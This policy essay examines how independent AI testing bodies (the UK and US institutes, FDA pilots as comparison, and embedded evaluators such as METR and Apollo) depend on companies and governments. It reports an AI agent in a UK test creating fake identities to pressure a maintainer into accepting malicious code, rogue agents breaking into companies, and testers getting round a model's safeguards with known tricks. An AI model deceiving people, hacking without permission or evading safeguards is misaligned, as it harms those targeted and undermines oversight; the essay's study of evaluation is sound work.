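|---|---|---|
| Access to facts | Companies volunteered extra information, but the FDA still received full applications | The FDA would have received summaries of how products performed, and no application for some products |
| Interpretation | Companies explained their own measurements, while FDA staff compared several companies | Companies would have chosen many of the measurements, which would have made comparison harder |
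| People and money | FDA staff had the main responsibility for appraisals | Accredited outside appraisers might have done them |
| Continued cooperation | A company that withdrew still needed ordinary authorisation | The same, as long as the ordinary route remained |

The FDA differed most from the AI testing institutes in that it depended less on companies' continued cooperation. Companies could leave the pilot, but the FDA would still regulate them. It therefore had little reason to go easy on a company to keep it in the pilot, although with only nine participants, the pilot would have looked bad if several had left.

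One could argue that the pilot worked as a safeguard. The FDA tested the idea alongside its normal process, let no product onto the market through the shortcut, and published findings that counted against its own proposal. An agency controlled by the companies would probably not have done all this. The companies seem to have had no complaints, since RAPS's *MedCon* (2022) reported that people at an industry session were largely positive about the experience.

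But this outcome was partly due to the law. The FDA ended the pilot because it found the approach impractical under its existing powers, and it asked for new legislation to pursue similar ideas. With wider powers, it might have started relying on appraisals of companies sooner. The FDA was also evaluating its own programme, and it kept the companies' confidential information out of the report, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions in detail. Still, the FDA openly reported that product reviews were necessary, and wider powers would not have changed that finding.

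The finding matters for AI because many of the commitments in September's White House accord also concern companies rather than models. A company can have internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee, and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody found. Governments could copy the FDA's method by having one team judge a model from the company's safety procedures while another tests the model itself. If the first team often missed what the second found, officials would know not to rely on the procedures alone. But if such an experiment fails, governments have no established way of approving AI models to fall back on.

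### TEMPO

The FDA is taking a different risk with its current pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. TEMPO lets selected companies supply digital health devices to patients before the FDA has authorised the devices for that use. The devices must be for patients in ACCESS, a payment scheme run by Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. ACCESS began in July 2026 and rewards providers for improving patients' health.

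The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, according to *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, its guide for applicants:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes;
- more advanced conditions of this kind, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease;
- chronic muscle and joint pain;
- depression and anxiety.

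A company can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale and some of the rules on experimental devices, informed consent and ethics review. Providers must still tell patients about the device's status and obtain their "enhanced consent", according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The FDA also excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients, and a clinician must supervise the treatment.

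Companies have to collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals and a statistical plan in advance, report regularly on injuries and new risks (every six months, for example), and set a date for seeking full authorisation. Setting the goals and plan in advance partly avoids the mistake of the early Pre-Cert appraisals, which had no fixed criteria, and makes it harder for a company to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

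By late August 2026 the FDA had accepted four companies, MedTech Dive reported:

| Company | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Uses glucose readings to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and to improve control of blood sugar |
| Cadence | Helps clinicians adjust medication for high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Provides talking therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician |
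| SonderMind | Offers an app for adults with depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

The Limbic and Cadence products use generative AI, for which the FDA has no formal guidance, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The FDA announced Dexcom's selection in July in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), where it acknowledged that it had not yet evaluated how well the devices in the pilot worked for these uses.

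Through TEMPO, the FDA could learn things that no application would show, such as whether older patients keep using a therapy app after the first month. But the companies collect the evidence about their own products, and data from ordinary use can be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people with depression use an app and 50 of them improve. The app probably helped if 45 would have improved without it, but it may have done harm if 55 would have. A comparison group could help distinguish these cases, but the FDA's list of suggested information does not mention one. Outsiders also have little evidence to assess. A consultant found in Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that Limbic had seven peer-reviewed papers, but that none of the other three companies had published much about the design of its studies.

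The FDA has kept its legal powers, which makes it less dependent than a testing institute would be. Participants must have a legal entity in a US state and keep their device records at a US site, which makes it easier for the FDA to inspect them and obtain the records. The FDA can also resume enforcing the rules it has set aside, though this may become harder once thousands of patients rely on a device and Medicare is paying for it. The FDA's response when a popular device misses its performance goals, or when a company keeps postponing its application, will be a good test of its independence.

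## What voluntary testing agreements let governments find and publish

The UK institute and the US centre rely on the same kind of voluntary access, so a company that falls out with them can release its next model without letting either see it. By contrast, a company that falls out with the FDA still has to deal with it before selling a risky new device. The UK institute and the US centre tested models together in 2024, but by November 2026 the UK institute was publishing findings about a named company's model, while the US centre had stopped publishing its research.

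### One evaluation, step by step

The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn, it and the UK institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published a joint report in November 2024, so this evaluation is easier to follow than most.

Anthropic offered the model before releasing it in October. No law in either country required it to.

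The version of a model that testers receive affects what they can learn. If a model refuses a question about a toxin, the testers don't find out whether it could have answered. Developers therefore often supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute has also run cyber tests with the developer's filters against hacking requests switched off. Testers need the safeguards switched on when they are judging the safeguards themselves.

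Neither body announced how many days the testers had, but they warned in their report that the testers' time and resources had been limited. President Trump's order on AI security, signed on 2 June 2026, set a maximum for some later tests. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before sharing them with other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The final limit is much closer to the industry figure, which is consistent with industry influence, but the administration also had its own reasons to hurry, since the order calls for rapid deployment of AI.

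The UK institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts, it has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 98% chance in 200. A tester with a small budget would therefore probably miss an ability that a criminal with a larger budget could probably use.

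The two governments' testers chose the subjects for the 2024 evaluation: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. According to NIST, experts from other US agencies can also take part, and the current agreements allow tests in classified settings. A company that doesn't know the questions in a classified test can't prepare its model for them.

The developer will probably hear the results before the public does. When the American body signed the 2024 agreements, it planned to give companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute. Early notice lets a company fix a weakness before criminals read about it, but it also lets the company dispute the finding. Neither government has explained how it would handle such a dispute.

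The two bodies published the 2024 report under their own names. Outsiders still know only some of the terms on which such tests take place:

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and models | The five companies with current US agreements | A full list of the models that each body has tested |
| Version | Developers often reduce or remove safeguards | Which safeguards they removed from which model |
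| Time | The 30-day maximum in the June order | How long most tests lasted |
| Tests | The general subjects, and some of the UK institute's software | The classified American cyber tests and their threshold |
| Results | Whatever the body publishes | Whether the company can demand changes or a delay |

The last row matters most for dependence. If a company can hold up a report, the public could read several honest reports and never learn that a more worrying one exists.

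### What £66m a year buys

The UK's AI Security Institute has far more money than the US centre. It puts its funding at £66m a year, which may be an older figure than the £80m that the head of MI6 mentioned in December 2026. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing programmes worth over £1.5bn. Its staff build their own testing tools and give some of them away, including Inspect, a program for running evaluations.

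ABC News puts the US centre's $10m a year at about an eighth of that. If an experienced AI researcher costs $400,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the centre's entire budget would pay for 25.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had the money and staff to compare models from rival companies over several years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models managed only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 but began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and models have since gone well beyond that. A company could run such tests on its own models but would find it harder to get pre-release versions of its competitors'.

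The AI Security Institute can also do some work without anyone's permission. In October 2026 it published a study of protein models that anyone can download, so no developer could have stopped the study by withholding access. The study tested whether developers can make such models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The method worked, but further training might undo it.

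A company that refuses early access may only delay the institute's work, because testers can study a model as ordinary customers once the company releases it to the public. But customers normally get the version with its safeguards on, and companies never release some models.

### Findings that a developer would not welcome

The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained findings unfavourable to Anthropic. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get round the model's built-in safeguards and succeeded in most cases. The British testers had similar results. According to the report, though, earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

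A more serious case came from one of the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests. An AI agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project run by people outside the test. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who noticed and refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. On 23 October 2026, the institute published an inquiry that named the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

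The institute published the inquiry less than two weeks after news that the White House had lifted a block on the institute's access to American models, so it had recently seen how easily it could lose that access. This is good evidence that it can criticise a developer on which it depends, rather than softening findings like this to protect its access, as critics of informal dialogue expect testers to do.

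The test is imperfect because the institute also had to explain its own conduct. Its staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's filters. The maintainer already knew that something odd had happened, so the institute might not have been able to keep the incident secret for long. A harder test would be a damaging result known only to the institute and the company, but outsiders seldom learn of such results unless somebody publishes them.

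In October 2026 the institute also published its own view of technical best practice for developing advanced AI. Companies don't have to follow it, but it gives ministers a standard that no developer wrote.

### When the models did not arrive

Outsiders can't calculate how often companies refuse to share a model with the UK institute. In a January 2026 parliamentary question, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. This secrecy may make companies more willing to take part, but it also hides whether any have stopped.

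The best-documented refusals come from later in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend exports of the models and keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting them down completely, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington replied that there was "zero chance".

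Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This is hard to reconcile with 2024 reports that the institute had been unable to examine some models, unless those models were less important or arrived late. Anthropic did let similar American organisations test Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

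Anthropic gave no reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic may instead have seen less need for outside testing because only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1. But the model had relaxed safeguards, which made independent testing more valuable. British testers also couldn't wait and study it as customers, because the public could not use it.

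By 25 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold their next models from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was Anthropic's second such decision in a month. This time the reason was known: the White House had reportedly asked that American agencies finish their reviews first. On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the White House had reversed its position.

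None of these cases shows a company punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding. The US government was responsible for at least two of the interruptions, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the reason for the Mythos 5.1 decision. But whoever is to blame, the institute can't test a model it can't get. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use advanced AI are moving out of open politics and into national security. If so, good relations with companies will do less and less to secure Britain's access.

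### Growth deals and research money

The British government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and improve its public services. It renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025. In the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow and promised to seek further agreements with leading AI companies. OpenAI signed one in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December.

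A separate unit, not the testers, negotiated the Anthropic partnership. But the institute belongs to the government's technology department, whose ministers promote both AI safety and AI investment. A minister who has just announced a company's investment may not want his own testers to embarrass the company a week later. The inquiry into Mythos 5 suggests that such pressure does not stop publication, since it was published when Anthropic had been the government's partner for well over a year.

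Companies also help fund research that the institute organises. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic were among the early backers, and OpenAI later contributed about £5.6m, roughly a fifth of the £27m then available. The fund supports outside researchers and doesn't pay the institute's testers, so a company couldn't threaten the testers' salaries by withdrawing its money.

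The greater danger is what the fund leaves out. If companies fund alignment research but not, for example, studies of how AI affects wages, more researchers will work on alignment, even if all of them are fully independent. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of the institute's budget for one year, so a large effect is unlikely for now.

### Why the US centre stopped publishing

When NIST announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026, it said the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

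Some of the US centre's most prominent public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download these models, so the centre needed no agreement with DeepSeek and didn't risk losing access by publishing criticism. It has therefore described the faults of a foreign rival's models in some detail, but has published few of its tests of unreleased American models. The reason might be confidentiality rather than favouritism, because American companies share models on the understanding that the government will protect their secrets.

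On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter of 26 June to let publication resume as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August more members of Congress began asking about the lack of publications. The centre was still not publishing in November, although officials had finished the new testing framework three months earlier.

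One security argument for holding back some results is that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show attackers which model to use and how to get the best from it. But that hardly justifies a general halt to publication, since the centre could publish a summary without the methods, as the UK institute has done.

From what is known so far, the government silenced its own testers, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI company asked it to. OpenAI had publicly called for more support for the centre, and American companies gained nothing obvious from the end of critical reports about DeepSeek.

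The centre's director, Chris Fall, also resigned in July. He had taken over in April, after the Commerce Department dropped its first choice. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still running both agencies.

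### The undisclosed August framework

The June order assigned much of the work on cyber testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses the US centre, has only a consulting role.

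The order also told these agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Companies can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access and help choose which trusted partners receive the model next. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures the framework uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met AI companies the next day to discuss the framework (Fortune, 2026), which the public could not read.

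That is a very private form of informal technical dialogue. A regulator that drafts a rule with companies normally has to publish the draft eventually, so researchers can compare it with what the companies wanted. Here outsiders can see only how the order itself changed from its May draft. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role.

In September, 28 organisations from across American politics, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market R Street Institute, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller developers. They accepted that the government might need to keep parts of it secret.

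Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked officials about industry's influence on the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to release key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

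These critics haven't shown that companies captured the framework, and they can't without seeing it. As long as it is secret, the administration can't show that it resisted pressure either. It could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules on who gets access, how long agencies have and what follows from a bad result.

### Reporting to the White House

The account of informal reporting to a White House office comes from two former officials who would not give their names, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the US centre.

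Supporters have reason to hope that the centre will get more attention and money. With $10m and no permanent director, it may struggle to get a hearing from the NSA or the Treasury, but a White House official can call a meeting that they will attend. Urgent findings from the centre may also reach the president faster.

Critics worry more about the centre's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

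A testing body can be close to politicians and still publish, as the UK institute does while being part of a government department and having the backing of the prime minister's office. The American arrangement is worrying because it is informal. If a White House adviser asks the centre to drop a paragraph, no known rule requires anyone to record the request. Critics can point to the halt in June, when officials used their influence to stop publication, but they have no such evidence that anyone changed a result.

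### Who chose the risks

If companies had taught governments which risks to worry about, the companies' lists should have come first and the governments' lists should be similar. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The UK institute announced its areas of work in November 2023, after Anthropic but before the other two.

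| Risk | Early company frameworks | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All three | Since 2023 | A priority |
| Hacking | A main category for OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Since 2023 | A priority, and the subject of the August framework |
| Models that act on their own or speed up AI research | All three | Since 2023 | Tested AI development in 2024, but not a named priority in 2025 |
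| Persuasion and manipulation | OpenAI, which removed it in April 2025 | Still studies it | Not a named priority |
| Bias | None | Not a focus since February 2025 | Not a named priority |

Lutnick set the American priorities in June 2025, when he told the renamed centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The companies' lists have changed too. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

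The lists overlap heavily, but the dates don't suggest that governments simply copied companies. In July 2023, before any of the three companies had published its framework, the White House persuaded leading developers to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, for models that copy themselves, and for bias.

An earlier paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues (May 2023), proposed testing models for skills such as hacking, persuasion, acquiring weapons and spreading to other computers. The writers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. They included Jade Leung, then at OpenAI and now the UK institute's chief technology officer, and Yoshua Bengio, now on the institute's advisory board.

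The shared list therefore seems to come from a fairly small community that moves between companies, universities and government. This is closer to Kwak's account of cultural capture than to lobbying, because people who trained together may overlook the same dangers without intending to mislead anyone. But weapons and cyberattacks are also obvious subjects for a government to study, and military officials with no contact with AI researchers would probably list both.

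#### Governments narrowed the list

Governments have since dropped some risks from their institutes' work, which companies could not have done on their own. When the UK institute changed its name, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what it would focus on instead. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", which suggests that bias had not been a large part of it.

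The change suited companies, at least a little. Google and Microsoft argued during the drafting of the EU's code of practice that assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination should be optional. But there is no evidence that they or Anthropic asked Britain for the change, and the government, which was keen on growth and defence, had its own reasons for it. The UK institute also still studies a wide range of subjects, including whether models can influence people's views, whether humans can control a misaligned model and how society can cope as AI spreads.

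The United States narrowed its agenda more. In a May 2026 letter, ARI urged the White House to consider reviewing models before deployment for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, to carry out AI research on their own, and to manipulate people. The June order mentions only cyber capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that officials completed the framework weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies. The break-ins were a good reason to care about hacking, but they were also a reason to test whether models act without permission, which the order does not call for.

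On this point the American government now asks less of the companies than they have asked of themselves. This counts against the view that companies always push governments to consider fewer risks. The companies may still have influenced the framework, since they helped to design it, but a company that wanted a narrow one would not have needed to persuade the White House.

Each company writes its own thresholds for acceptable risk, and the NSA's director secretly sets the American government's threshold for cyber risk. Only people with clearance could tell whether the NSA's threshold resembles a company's.

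### How dependent each body is

The two bodies differ most in their money and their exposure to political pressure. Neither has a legal right to see a model. The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence so far:

| Kind of dependence | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access to facts | High for unreleased and restricted models | High for unreleased American models, low for models anyone can download |
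| Interpretation | Fairly low, with over 100 technical staff and its own tools | Medium, with little money but help from other agencies |
| People and money | Low for testing, somewhat higher for outside research | Low on companies, but very exposed to politicians |
| Continued cooperation | High, as September 2026 showed | Medium, because the government has other ways to press companies |

The low rating for interpretation is the strongest point in favor of the British approach. When the UK institute warned that low-budget tests understate cyber risk, it was correcting how developers measure their own products, which an official who had learned everything from company briefings could hardly have done.

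The US centre's agreements are as voluntary as Britain's, but companies have more to lose by leaving. In June the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, used export controls to make Anthropic shut down its two newest models within days of their launch. Any American developer deciding whether to cooperate with the centre will remember this. The government can use persuasion or a drastic order but has few penalties in between, a difficulty Ayres and Braithwaite would recognise.

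Britain has no comparable power over American companies. Its ministers could double the UK institute's budget, and the institute would still have no new models to test if Anthropic or the White House refused access. The US centre had access to the models and completed more than 40 evaluations, but an instruction from its own government stopped it publishing the results.

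## Can outside evaluators give regulators a second source?

A regulator could still hear from outside evaluators when its own testers have no model to examine or can't publish what they find. These evaluators are non-governmental organisations that assess a company's models or safety claims, usually on terms they agree with the company. When an evaluator disagrees with a developer, officials learn that there is a dispute and what to ask about next, even if they can't settle it themselves.

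An outside evaluator helps a regulator more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the developer. Suppose 100 models have a dangerous ability, and the developers' own tests miss it in 20 of them. An evaluator that also misses 20, but for unrelated reasons, would catch about 16 of the developers' 20 misses. An evaluator that relies on the developers' methods and records might also miss 20 overall but catch only 4 of the developers' misses. In the other 16 cases, both sources would tell the regulator that a dangerous model was safe.

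Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses harm a model could do earlier, while the company is using it internally. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, gives the example of a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test. An evaluator has to work inside the company to catch such problems, and the company controls what the evaluator sees there.

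### The terms announced in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

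Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator, which a bank can't ask to leave.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,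 thought this looked much like contract work. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
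| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

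Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

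The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these restrictions for a regulator, because the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company is to find risks that arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms it has described don't include sending them to any public body. Its list of refused requests could still be very useful, because a regulator with the power to demand information could ask for exactly those items.

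### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had employee-like access. In October 2026 it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

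METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the private version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

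A regulator could learn more from METR's reasons than from its verdict. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the verdict stops applying as models improve. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A year would probably be far too long for officials to rely on the October verdict.

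Officials also learn from the review that the private examples exist, which they might not have known otherwise. The EU AI Office could use its legal powers to request them from Anthropic, while the UK institute would have to rely on the company's cooperation. Neither has to accept METR's reading of the examples.

METR's reviews have also exposed disagreements and mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was part of Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

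A larger disagreement came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know about this dispute, but METR published the review nearly four months after the date in question, too late for anyone to act on it before Anthropic used the models.

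### Parliament asks for the evidence

British MPs have already tried to follow up one of METR's reports. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to study how fast the company's models were improving, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

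On 27 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

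Anthropic has a reasonable case against publication, since details that help rivals build stronger models faster could add to the danger. Its case against giving the committee a confidential copy is weaker, although a committee can leak. The committee is not a regulator, so we can't infer from its experience how the EU AI Office would fare. But for now the MPs must take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

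### How independent METR is

In all three reviews of Anthropic's risk claims, METR criticised the evidence or part of the argument but agreed that risk was low. That judgement may be correct, but a group that wanted to keep its access might also write such reviews, criticising the details while conceding the conclusion the company cared about most.

METR has described how its relationships with AI companies affect its work. Early in 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could have silently withdrawn from the project before approving the use of its private information. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".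 It attributed some of these choices to needing good working relationships with companies, but stood by its conclusions.

METR's disclosure that it omitted claims is some of the most direct evidence that the need for access can soften what an evaluator publishes. The omissions may have been minor, and METR may have left the claims out because it couldn't defend them, as any careful writer would. Readers can't see the claims, so they have to trust METR on both points. METR's candour counts in its favour, since an organisation trying to hide its dependence would be unlikely to volunteer this.

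*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These points show a risk of bias much like the one Kwak described among bank regulators, but they don't show that METR got a finding wrong.

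Governments also rely on METR, so their assessments may not be independent of METR's. METR gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and is a partner of the UK institute. If officials in Brussels and London both reached the same view of a model with METR's help, a minister might count METR and the two government bodies as three separate sources, even though all three views came mostly from METR.

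### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need AI firms' employees to be willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

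The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, they said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs, and a company can enforce a sound rule more strictly when it dislikes the result. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the messages to METR said, what rules were in force at the time and how OpenAI treated similar breaches. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, though nobody has measured whether they have become more careful.

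The agreements OpenAI announced five weeks later set formal rules for such conversations. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, NPR reported. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, and clear rules may protect employees who follow them. But the mine inspectors in Braithwaite's fieldwork learned a lot from quiet tips, and few people will give one if their employer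 has to be asked to confirm it.

### Who pays and who chooses

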